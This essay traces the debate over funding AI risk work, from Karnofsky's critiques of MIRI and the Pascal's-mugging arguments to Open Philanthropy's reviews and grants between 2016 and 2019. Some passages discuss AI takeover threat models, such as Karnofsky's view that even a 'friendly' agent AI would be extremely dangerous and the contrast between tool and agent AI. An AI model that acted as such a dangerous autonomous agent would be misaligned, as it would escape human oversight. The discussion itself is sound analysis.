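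Toby Ord, a philosopher and a representative of Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities, agreed that raw estimates need adjusting. But he thought Karnofsky had treated two questions as one: whether to maximise expected value, and how to calculate it. Amodei replied that maximising expected value might be the right goal but a poor working method, because the calculation is usually too hard and rules of thumb do better. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) places the essay among proposed remedies for the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be one whose value has been overestimated. Funders who compare hundreds of charities and pick the one with the highest estimate are especially prone to this error.

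### Heavier tails

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, pointed out that a bell curve leaves almost no room for outstanding charities. About one in tens of thousands would be more than four standard deviations above the mean, and one in hundreds of billions more than seven. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Someone who held Karnofsky's prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did far more good than most charity, because a hoax would always seem more likely.

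Shulman also argued that the prior leads to an absurd prediction, that humanity is doomed. For a few million dollars a year, astronomers had found and tracked 90% of the asteroids large enough to repeat the extinction of the dinosaurs. If humanity has a long future, that work was immensely cost-effective. The prior rules out charities that cost-effective, so anyone who accepts it must conclude that humanity has no long future. Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and thought that nobody should be able to predict the end of civilisation from an opinion about charities.

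Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold a normal prior over lives saved, and said he had used one for simplicity. He thought the exact curve mattered less than whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his broad conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that meets this condition, and expected "major strange and problematic implications", such as having to pay Pascal's mugger, from a prior that doesn't. He said he hadn't proved this.

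MIRI paid for a full reply, Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). Kaas warned that people who estimate a charity's value may already have allowed for how rare good charities are, so a second adjustment would count the same doubt twice. He mainly objected that Karnofsky's prior was far too confident. Under its bell curve, a charity ten standard deviations above average is about 10^22 times less likely than an average one. Kaas thought past experience could not justify such extreme odds, just as seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere does not justify betting a million to one on the colour of the first swan seen in the southern.

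To show how low the probabilities would have to be, he supposed that an estimate is either right or worthless. Salamon's eight lives per dollar comes to roughly ten cents a life, against about $1,000 for international aid, so aid is the better buy only if her figure has less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But this leaves out a likely kind of mistake, in which a product of guesses is thousands of times too high but not worthless. Karnofsky had also already criticised this procedure, in which someone discounts a huge estimate by a fixed factor and finds that it is still huge.

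Kaas gives a more useful example, using a heavier-tailed prior in which extreme values are rare but not practically impossible. He measured a charity by X, the number of lives it saves per million dollars, with a minimum of 10. He made the probability of exceeding X inversely proportional to X^1.5. Aid at $1,000 a life saves 1,000 people per million dollars, and he supposed that work on existential risk is claimed to save 100,000. The first row below is his case, and the other two change only the exponent. The last column is each number of lives multiplied by its probability, a rough measure of how much each claim counts before any evidence is offered for it.

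| Exponent | Chance of 1,000 lives or more | Chance of 100,000 lives or more | Aid's weight against existential risk's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 against 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 against 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 100 against 1,000 |

With an exponent of 1.5, which meets Karnofsky's condition, aid starts ten times ahead. The existential-risk charity can catch up if the evidence for its claim is ten times as strong, which is a reasonable requirement. With an exponent of 1, the two start level. Below 1, the larger claim starts ahead without any evidence, and a still larger claim would beat it, so Pascal's mugger can win by making a large enough claim.

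Kaas thought that good evidence could easily overcome odds of a million to one. Someone who runs into an acquaintance in a foreign country recognises them at once, even though the odds against meeting that person may have been billions to one. They are right to trust that recognition because a familiar face is very strong evidence, but donors rarely get evidence that strong about whether a research programme is preventing a catastrophe.

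Kaas also considered whether aid might help the far future indirectly, by speeding up economic growth and therefore the settlement of space. If a poor country of 100 million people changes the date of settlement by a month, saving one of its inhabitants brings the date forward by about 25 milliseconds. He estimated that $1 million spent on existential risk would do as much good if it had one chance in millions of billions of preventing extinction. But growth could also make humanity safer or less safe, and even a tiny effect on safety would outweigh a gain of milliseconds.

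Karnofsky agreed with the title of Kaas's article. He said that the adjustment defeated only charities that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument for their own effectiveness. Kaas didn't think donors should support a charity just because it claimed large enough stakes, and he wrote that MIRI was not gambling on a tiny chance that its work would turn out to be relevant. The remaining question was whether MIRI had a strong argument for its effectiveness, on which Karnofsky had already given his opinion.

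### The May 2012 review

Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, the forum of the institute's supporters. GiveWell stood by its decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments. He made three objections to the institute's case.

Karnofsky's first objection was that an AI designed to be friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Suppose the institute built a very powerful AI, had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and got 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where even after decades of practice, proofs of security still turn out to be wrong or to rest on a wrong definition of security. An all-powerful AI would give its designers no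 chance to experiment first and learn from mistakes.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps compares routes and shows the user the best one, whereas an agent would choose the route and drive it. Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent system could work as a tool, that this would be much safer, and that people could use such a tool to work out how to build a safe agent. In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming that advanced AI had to be an agent.

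Third, he thought the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Less general AI systems might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Friendliness might instead come as part of ordinary engineering, since programmers already judged systems like Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful they were. He thought there was over a 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

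Even with these large doubts, the chance of success isn't minuscule. If the theory has a 10% chance of being relevant and a friendly AI then has a 10% chance of turning out well, the chance of success is 1%. With billions of lives at stake, a donor might well accept those odds. Karnofsky's stronger claim was that the institute could increase the risk of extinction. He thought its work would most likely have no effect, but that any effect it did have would be harmful.

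He listed other doubts about the scenario: advanced AI might be a long way off or less powerful than the institute expected, and even a hostile AI might prefer to negotiate. He said that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to invest in.

Karnofsky then asked whether the institute was the kind of organisation to bet on. He had never seen it clearly answer any of his three objections, although persuading people of the danger was one of its main goals. It also lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters had mentioned Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement by either man agreeing with its specific views. Its staff and supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational, and he thought they should demonstrate this through successful businesses, prizes or clear innovations.

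This was connected to his complaint about feedback loops, meaning ways for an organisation to find out that it is failing. The institute had set itself few goals more definite than designing a new website or publishing more papers. Karnofsky suggested that it seek endorsements from people who were hard to convince, or develop harmless inventions to sell. He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, which was 22% of that year's budget. He warned that people imagining what a charity might achieve tend to think of organisations they have heard of, which are mostly successful.

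Under the heading "But if there's even a chance …", Karnofsky addressed supporters who conceded that the institute had weak arguments and a mediocre staff, but told him its goal was so important that it would be a good investment even at a tiny probability of success. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, referred readers to his two posts from 2011, and noted that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument.

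He considered reducing global catastrophic risks, particularly those that might end in human extinction, relatively promising for philanthropy, and GiveWell Labs planned to investigate the cause. But he didn't think a donor should support an organisation just because it was the only one working on an important problem. Donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund reserved for it and wait for something better. He thought withholding money this way would probably help the institute's mission more than giving would, because it would pressure the institute to improve.

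### How the institute replied

The institute's director, Muehlhauser, read a draft of the review. He told Karnofsky that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, and that the rest were incorrect but the institute had never answered them clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this response strongly in the institute's favour.

In the discussion below the review, Muehlhauser was harsher about his own organisation than Karnofsky had been. When another participant suggested that recent improvements had needed more money, Muehlhauser replied that a donor database, a strategic plan, expense tracking and proper bookkeeping were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that the institute had gone without them for 11 years. When he took over and telephoned its advisers, most of them said that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.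 Muehlhauser, whose institute taught rationality, blamed the delay on "a gap in general rationality".

Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the criticism in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) and answered only the second objection. He and Muehlhauser held that a tool would also be dangerous, and that comparing tools with other designs was already part of a friendly AI researcher's job. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had shown that some very powerful tools would be dangerous and then dismissed the whole category. Muehlhauser also argued that the first objection depended on the second. This argument has some merit, because if every kind of advanced AI is as dangerous as Karnofsky feared, the world needs more safety research. Karnofsky's estimate of 90% counts against the institute mainly if it was ignoring a safer approach.

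### The 2014 exchange

In early 2014 Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued at length by email, and an edited version of the exchange is public. Karnofsky explained why he had avoided saying what he thought of the far future. He had "no clue" how likely humanity was to colonise the stars. He was not confident enough to put the probability that Bostrom's argument was correct as low as 10^−10, but he also refused to put it higher and accept whatever followed. By contrast, he understood something about Africa and could see a way to do a lot of good there.

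Readers had told Karnofsky that any answer would commit him to one of three embarrassing positions: he didn't care about future people, he gave space colonisation an absurdly low probability, or he believed that bed nets were the best way to achieve it. He firmly denied only the first. He valued future people as much as present ones, though he wasn't sure that creating a person was as good as saving one. He left open whether his choice implied an absurdly low probability, and he didn't think it crazy to suppose that giving to Africa was the best way to help the far future. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* gives a reason for his reluctance to state a probability. If two people both put the chance of an event at 50%, one after careful study and the other because they have no idea, the second should be more hesitant to act on that estimate.

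Karnofsky compared the ordinary donor to a dentist. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend the next week doing whatever would most benefit Africa, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend it working as a dentist. He argued that donors who understand bed nets but not AI should likewise pay for bed nets until they know more. Yudkowsky had thought Karnofsky was claiming that the charity with the best-documented record of saving lives would also happen to be the best for the far future, which Yudkowsky found wildly unreasonable. He found the dentist argument far more reasonable, though not necessarily true.

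The analogy works for someone choosing where to send this year's donation. It is less useful to a foundation, which can hire people to study a subject for years. If every funder waited to understand a new field before paying anyone to look into it, the field would never start. Karnofsky saw this limit and wrote that he could and should be learning more about AI.

Yudkowsky worried that such doubts turn into an excuse for inaction. In 2009 he was so sceptical of economists that he expected the American government's stimulus plan to achieve nothing. By 2014 he believed that there would have been another Great Depression if the government and the Federal Reserve had shared his doubts and abandoned their plans. Karnofsky replied that the sensible course of action depends on what a person knows. He thought the Federal Reserve was right to act, but that if someone had offered Yudkowsky control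 of it in 2009, Yudkowsky should have handed it back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

Muehlhauser thought MIRI had given outsiders very little reason to believe it. Few people can spend 5,000 hours studying AI, forecasting and moral philosophy, so they judge an unorthodox group by quick tests. He listed five:

1. Do accomplished academics in AI or technology forecasting seem to agree with the group?
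2. Do its researchers have normal credentials in the relevant fields?
3. Do even the most capable people have a record of working out the kind of thing it claims to have worked out?
4. Does it submit its arguments to peer review?
5. Does it know why credentialed academics disagree, describe their arguments fairly and show why its own view is better?

Muehlhauser thought MIRI mostly failed all five tests. An outsider could reasonably conclude that MIRI, like most unorthodox groups, was probably wrong. He also believed that AI experts usually dismissed MIRI quickly, without examining its arguments in detail. The two problems reinforced each other, because academics wouldn't spend time on a group that failed the tests, and MIRI therefore learned little from them. He thought this was fixable and that fixing it was critical.

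A group can improve its results on four of these tests, but the third depends on the subject. Even careful people will do badly on it if they make claims about technology decades ahead. The tests also measure how believable a group looks to people who can't check its work, so a mistaken group with good manners and credentials could pass most of them. Karnofsky thought Muehlhauser was treating the matter too much as public relations. He thought the main benefit of engaging with critics was that MIRI might learn something.

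He gave a lot of weight to the first test. MIRI had existed for years, was well known and made claims of enormous importance, so he took the continuing lack of impressive endorsements as evidence that it was wrong. The technical people he had met through GiveWell thought so too. Yudkowsky asked whether they doubted that an enormous change was coming, that the world was failing to prepare for it, or that MIRI could help. He believed they mostly rejected the second claim, because they didn't understand how hard the problem was. He also said it was sensible to fund a less than polished organisation if nobody else was trying to do the most important thing.

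Karnofsky agreed with that as a rule but doubted that it applied. He had often come up with an exciting idea that nobody seemed to be working on, then found that capable people were already working on a better version under another name. He had long suspected that the same was true of MIRI's work. By 2014 he had largely changed his mind, after seeing Muehlhauser's efforts to find relevant experts and coming to think better of the group's technical talent.

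He was now willing to assume that human-level AI might arrive within 50 years, and thought it reasonable for MIRI to explore whether this would transform the world. He still doubted its detailed account of what the danger would be and which skills would prevent it. He expected the best giving opportunity to look more like MIRI than like the Against Malaria Foundation, but he didn't yet know which speculative project it was, and thought funding bed nets was better than picking one at random. He told the other two that they were probably "onto something important". Within a few years he was helping to direct large grants to work on AI risk, including MIRI's.

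## Open Philanthropy's change of mind and its grants to MIRI

GiveWell Labs grew into the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation with Karnofsky as its executive director. In September 2016 it announced a $500,000 grant to MIRI, the group he had declined to recommend four years earlier. On the same day, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of funding work on AI risk.

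### The experts' silence

Karnofsky first heard MIRI's ideas in 2007. He found them fascinating and could see why they might matter, but he felt unqualified to judge them, so he looked at who else took them seriously and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he assumed that any subject this important would have experts, that MIRI's staff weren't those experts, and that the real ones had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage. By 2012 he thought the counterargument was the distinction between tools and agents, which his friends in technical jobs often found intuitive.

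In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. They didn't necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the danger.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, tested Karnofsky's theory. He had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. The book received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving an AI system objectives that match human values. The criticisms Karnofsky read didn't persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher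 using his own argument about tools. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, who would have recognised those points if they had refuted them long ago.

Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist. The open letter that followed the conference was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, and he didn't treat it as one. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks mixed technical and social questions and had no direct bearing on any near-term problem.

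Progress in AI also weakened his argument about tools. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for successful actions, and he thought this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He had known in 2012 that both developments were possible but had thought them unlikely.

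Reinterpreting the experts' silence removes a reason to doubt MIRI but gives no new reason to believe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out 32% confident that the danger is real, and thinks experts are nine times as likely to stay silent if it is imaginary as if it is real. Their silence should then lower that confidence to 5%. If the person later decides that the experts would have been silent either way, because they had never looked, the confidence should return to 32%. Raising it further takes separate evidence, such as Russell's agreement or what Karnofsky had learned about reinforcement learning.

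Much of Karnofsky's evidence about what AI researchers thought came second-hand, from friends and from reports of a meeting. His social circle had also changed. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and who became the main investigator for the MIRI grant. Karnofsky acknowledged this influence but thought it was relatively minor.

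### Long shots and infinitesimal chances

None of this persuaded Karnofsky to accept the argument from tiny probabilities. He had heard it from so many of MIRI's supporters that for some time he thought it was his main disagreement with them. Once he knew the staff of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute better, he found that the key people there made little use of it. They expected to argue that the scenarios they worried about were fairly probable, though "fairly probable" might mean only "at least 1%" or "at least 10%".

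In the document, Karnofsky also kept most of the advice he had given ordinary donors in 2014. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws.

He had changed his mind about projects that might fail and couldn't easily measure their progress. He had once thought that people rarely achieved much without feedback loops. Then GiveWell Labs looked through 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and he found them more numerous and more impressive than he had expected. Many had turned out close to the original plan. He was also impressed that Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA had produced great value with very little competition or accountability. He didn't believe these were just the lucky survivors among thousands of failures, because so many of the philanthropic successes came from a few of the largest foundations. He was relying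 on his own reading of history, without a matching list of failures, and he called his reasons "far from conclusive".

Open Philanthropy called its approach hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed on a large scale. The arithmetic differs from that of Pascal's mugging, though the two can sound alike. A foundation that makes 100 independent grants, each with a one in ten chance of success, can expect ten successes and has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of none. If each grant has a one in a million chance, the foundation has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one success, so it will almost certainly spend all its money without achieving anything or learning which grants were wise.

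AI safety grants share a risk. If advanced AI turns out to be harmless, none of them will have prevented any harm, however good the research. A foundation can spread that risk only by funding other causes too. Open Philanthropy also funded work on farm animal welfare and pandemics.

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little others were doing) and tractability (how much a funder could achieve). In 2016 Karnofsky argued that AI risk was important partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. By this he meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. His view of how soon this might happen had shifted considerably during 2015.

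After *Superintelligence* and a large gift from Elon Musk to AI safety research, he had worried that the events that convinced him might have convinced everyone else too, and that the field was no longer neglected enough to need his money. Open Philanthropy looked closely at the Future of Life Institute's grant competition, which Musk's gift paid for, and decided to add to its funds. It also commissioned a survey of the whole field from Daniel Dewey, who later became its programme officer for AI risk. By 2016 it still knew of few people or organisations working on the problem full-time.

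The 10% is the probability that the technology arrives within those 20 years, so the baseline risk of disaster would be lower. If one arrival in ten ended in disaster, which is another invented figure, the baseline risk would be 1% over the same period. Open Philanthropy had to examine MIRI's research to find out whether it would reduce that risk.

### Reviewing MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff because a large grant would pay for more new staff. All five results came from MIRI's "Agent Foundations" agenda, a highly theoretical programme on how an ideal reasoner should work.

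Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers, mainly for its relevance to AI risk. Eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, judged the papers' arguments, novelty and difficulty, though the numbers given for the separate papers add up to only seven external reviews. The fifth result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, from a presentation.

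Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had forecast the verdicts before the papers went out for review. He later published his forecasts with his reply in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016).

| Result | External reviews | Soares's chance of a "good" external verdict | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 1 | 10% | Technically impressive |
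| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 2 | 20% | Neither external reviewer impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 2 | 8% | Both external reviewers critical |
| Logical induction | 0 | No forecast | Reviewed by Christiano and Dewey only |

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about logical systems that reason about themselves. One possible use is a program that checks each new version of itself before installing it. Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently powerful, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that a successor using the same logic is safe to install. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of such systems inside HOL, an existing logic for computer-checked proofs. The tower can be as tall as the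 user likes, but a taller one needs a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets.

The external review, published in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), was favorable. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. But Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and the reviewer warned that it might fail at scale.

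Open Philanthropy's advisers found the paper less useful for their own purposes. They expected real AI systems to rely on learned rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems, so they thought the logical obstacle would probably never come up. One adviser rated the work about as promising as other AI safety proposals, and another less promising than usual. The paper, MIRI's most impressive, therefore did little to persuade them that MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

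"Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" deal with uncertainty about mathematics. Nobody has worked out the 10^100th digit of π. Standard probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, because the answer is fixed. Someone who can't compute the digit would sensibly say one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory of probability that allows such answers and still obeys some rules of good reasoning.

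"Inductive Coherence" describes a method for assigning probabilities that respect the logical relations between statements and settle over time. One external reviewer complained that the method's running time grows double-exponentially, and strongly suspected that nobody could tell how far an early probability was from its final value. An adviser made the related safety point that the method guarantees good behaviour eventually, but that before then a system using it could be certain of something it hadn't proved.

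"Asymptotic Convergence" is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One external reviewer found gaps in the proof but suspected that MIRI could fix them, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other reviewer thought "any competent graduate student" with enough mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two.

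Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions. Open Philanthropy said the reviewed output was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sample over-represented newer staff and left out a game theory paper that Soares thought reviewers would like better than most of the others. But MIRI had nominated all five results as noteworthy, and it had a strong incentive to choose its best work because it hoped to double its research team.

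The advisers also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was a problem for MIRI because Open Philanthropy considered the cause urgent partly because transformative AI might arrive early.

### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let it grow as fast as it could and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this because it had doubts about the research. It saw a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. The award dates from August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*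 (2016).

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for not refusing altogether. It might have misjudged the research, both because few people were clearly qualified to assess it and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. MIRI would increase the number of people working on AI safety, and its unusual pessimism would make their views more varied. Some of its researchers were starting a second agenda closer to machine learning. MIRI had also written in depth about value alignment as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. A small part of the money was thanks for the time its senior staff had put into the review.

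MIRI's early writing may have been worth far more than $500,000, but it was already done by the time of the 2016 grant. It adds to the grant's expected value only if it shows that MIRI will do something comparable again, which Open Philanthropy thought possible, or if rewarding it encourages other people to take up neglected problems.

The worry about having misjudged the research comes closest to a wager, because it amounts to saying that MIRI might be right and that much would then depend on the research. But Open Philanthropy also said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case for the research, a condition that someone relying on 10^50 future lives would have no reason to set.

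Open Philanthropy also had reservations about how MIRI communicated. It believed that MIRI was often idiosyncratic and undiplomatic, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment or reluctant to be associated with it. If so, some of the silence that Karnofsky had once taken as a sign of unstated counterarguments was a reaction to MIRI's behaviour.

MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date and its second-largest single contribution. Together with $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, it was to help double the research team, provided that other donors kept giving. During the fundraiser that followed, Soares worried that donors might be leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy or reading its criticism as advice to hold back, either of which would offset part of the grant. The fundraiser brought in $589,248 against a target of $750,000, though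 year-end gifts made up the difference.

### MIRI's reply

Soares accepted much of the criticism. Before the reviews, he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. He later conceded that its proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. He agreed with nearly everything in the harsher of the paper's two external reviews, and said that neither of the papers on mathematical uncertainty was particularly compelling alone. MIRI was interested in them because each captured one part of good reasoning, respect for logic in the first and respect for observed patterns in the second, and the simple methods for achieving the two weren't compatible.

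He thought the deeper disagreement was over two points. He believed it would be very hard to make a smarter-than-human AI safe unless people had a principled understanding of how it reasoned, and he expected they wouldn't have one by default. He also believed basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. Open Philanthropy's advisers seemed to him less worried about the first point and less hopeful about the second, and preferred to study the kind of system people were already building.

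One adviser had given double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. It corrects the tendency of Q-learning, a popular method of reinforcement learning, to overestimate how good a situation is. Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus efforts, but he thought the machine-learning community was already well placed to do such work, so MIRI would add more by taking on problems that nobody else would work on. This is a fair argument about marginal impact, as long as those problems aren't being neglected because they don't matter.

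In comments written before the reviews, Yudkowsky had argued that difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. He expected any technique that ended up in a safe AI to have a core so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for other people to see that they were unsolved. Some important ideas have been like this, but trivial ideas look the same to a reviewer, so a funder can't tell from an easy proof whether it has paid for an important idea or a trivial one.

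MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews were only weak evidence against MIRI. But outsiders could then test its claims only through very long conversations, and Dewey's 100 hours hadn't been enough.

Soares took the blame for this in a later online discussion. Dewey had asked him what specific failure an advanced AI would suffer if its programmers didn't understand uncertainty about mathematics. Soares said he had tried to answer directly, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems by working back from particular failures. Partway through, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, and they found many misunderstandings. An unconvinced critic replied that Dewey and Christiano had both worked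 with MIRI before, and that it was hard to imagine a fairer or friendlier hearing. If they still had doubts, the critic argued, the likelier explanation was that MIRI wasn't doing much good research. The critic bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable.

### The larger grant and Šešelja's criticism

The critic lost the bet in October 2017, when Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and the $1,000 also went to MIRI. The grant was worth $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate, and Open Philanthropy (2017) aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. Good Ventures lists the same sum and says most of it was for salaries.

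Logical induction was a major reason Open Philanthropy changed its mind. MIRI's researchers had combined the two approaches to mathematical uncertainty, and the result was more general and more interesting than either of the papers that had disappointed the reviewers. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety gave it a very positive review. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

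On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. But it wrote that the case for saying the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become more robust. This is the reasoning behind hits-based giving, but it depends on what "nontrivial" means, and Open Philanthropy didn't give a number. If the chance was 5%, the grant looks like an ordinary long shot, but if it was one in a million, the grant would need the kind of argument that Karnofsky had rejected.

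Dunja Šešelja, a philosopher of science, objected online that Open Philanthropy had given a very large sum with a very poor explanation. She argued that the foundation had relied on its old reasons, which had barely justified $500,000, and added one reviewer's enthusiasm for a paper that hadn't been peer-reviewed. She thought the award looked like a "buddy system". She noted that it was much larger than the European Research Council's most prestigious grants, and that about €1.5 million was usually considered enough to fund a team of five for five years.

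Šešelja had no objection to risky research. Her example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. Many geologists rejected the idea too early, but she argued that even then experts could have seen that it was worth pursuing, because it offered clear lines of investigation. She wanted Open Philanthropy to do the following:

- publish an open call stating the questions that projects should answer
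- have a panel of experts judge the proposals and the applicants' competence
- set milestones, and extend the funding only if a project met them
- consider dividing the money between two or more groups

A defender of the grant answered that Open Philanthropy couldn't list research questions in a call for proposals because AI alignment didn't yet have an agreed set. The defender argued that existing research teams would have responded to a large alignment fund by relabelling their current work, and that long conversations with a few promising groups would work better. The defender also thought that the long explanation from 2016 gave the main reasons for the 2017 grant, so the short one only had to cover what had changed. They added that a funder looking for rare, large successes would sometimes appear to be making silly mistakes, and that Open Philanthropy had probably known this grant would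 look like one.

Šešelja thought this amounted to asking people to trust the foundation. She replied that a new field may lack agreed methods, but that without any standards nobody can tell it from pseudoscience. She still wanted to know by what criteria MIRI counted as effective, and why other scientists couldn't do the same job.

The defender had a good argument against an open call, but not against milestones. In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned a thorough reassessment after two years. To renew its support then, it expected to need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of MIRI's theory, impressive results from the agenda closer to machine learning, or some other new benefit. It made the larger grant after 14 months, based on a result from the older, theoretical agenda. The new review reduced the doubts about technical quality, but it isn't clear how much it reduced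 the doubts about relevance, because Open Philanthropy described the reviewer's standing but not their reasons.

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, bringing the total of its three grants to $6,902,500 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). The new grant was for alignment research, workshops, internships and a summer fellows programme. Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before. In 2025, the year it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, the foundation still listed AI risk as a focus area, alongside biosecurity and forecasting.

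## The dispute among effective altruists over whether the odds are tiny

In August 2015, a year before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, an article in Vox brought the argument from tiny probabilities to a much wider public. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* after attending Effective Altruism Global, a conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good, and their movement grew partly out of GiveWell's work. Matthews complained that a movement that had started with global poverty was increasingly about computer science research to stop an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

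*My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), a blog post, reprints parts of the article. According to the post, people commonly told Matthews that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk would beat poverty relief, because 10^52 future people might exist. Matthews answered that a wizard who demanded $10 for a spell to prevent extinction could use the same reasoning.

Matthews also objected, more precisely, that the argument requires at least a rough estimate of how much a donation reduces the risk, and he had no faith that anyone understood the danger well enough to make one. Suppose a $1,000 gift to MIRI lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10^−17. With Bostrom's 10^52 lives at stake, the gift saves 10^35 lives in expectation. If it lowers the chance by only 10^−65, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life in expectation, which is too little to justify the gift.

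### Tornadoes and lottery tickets

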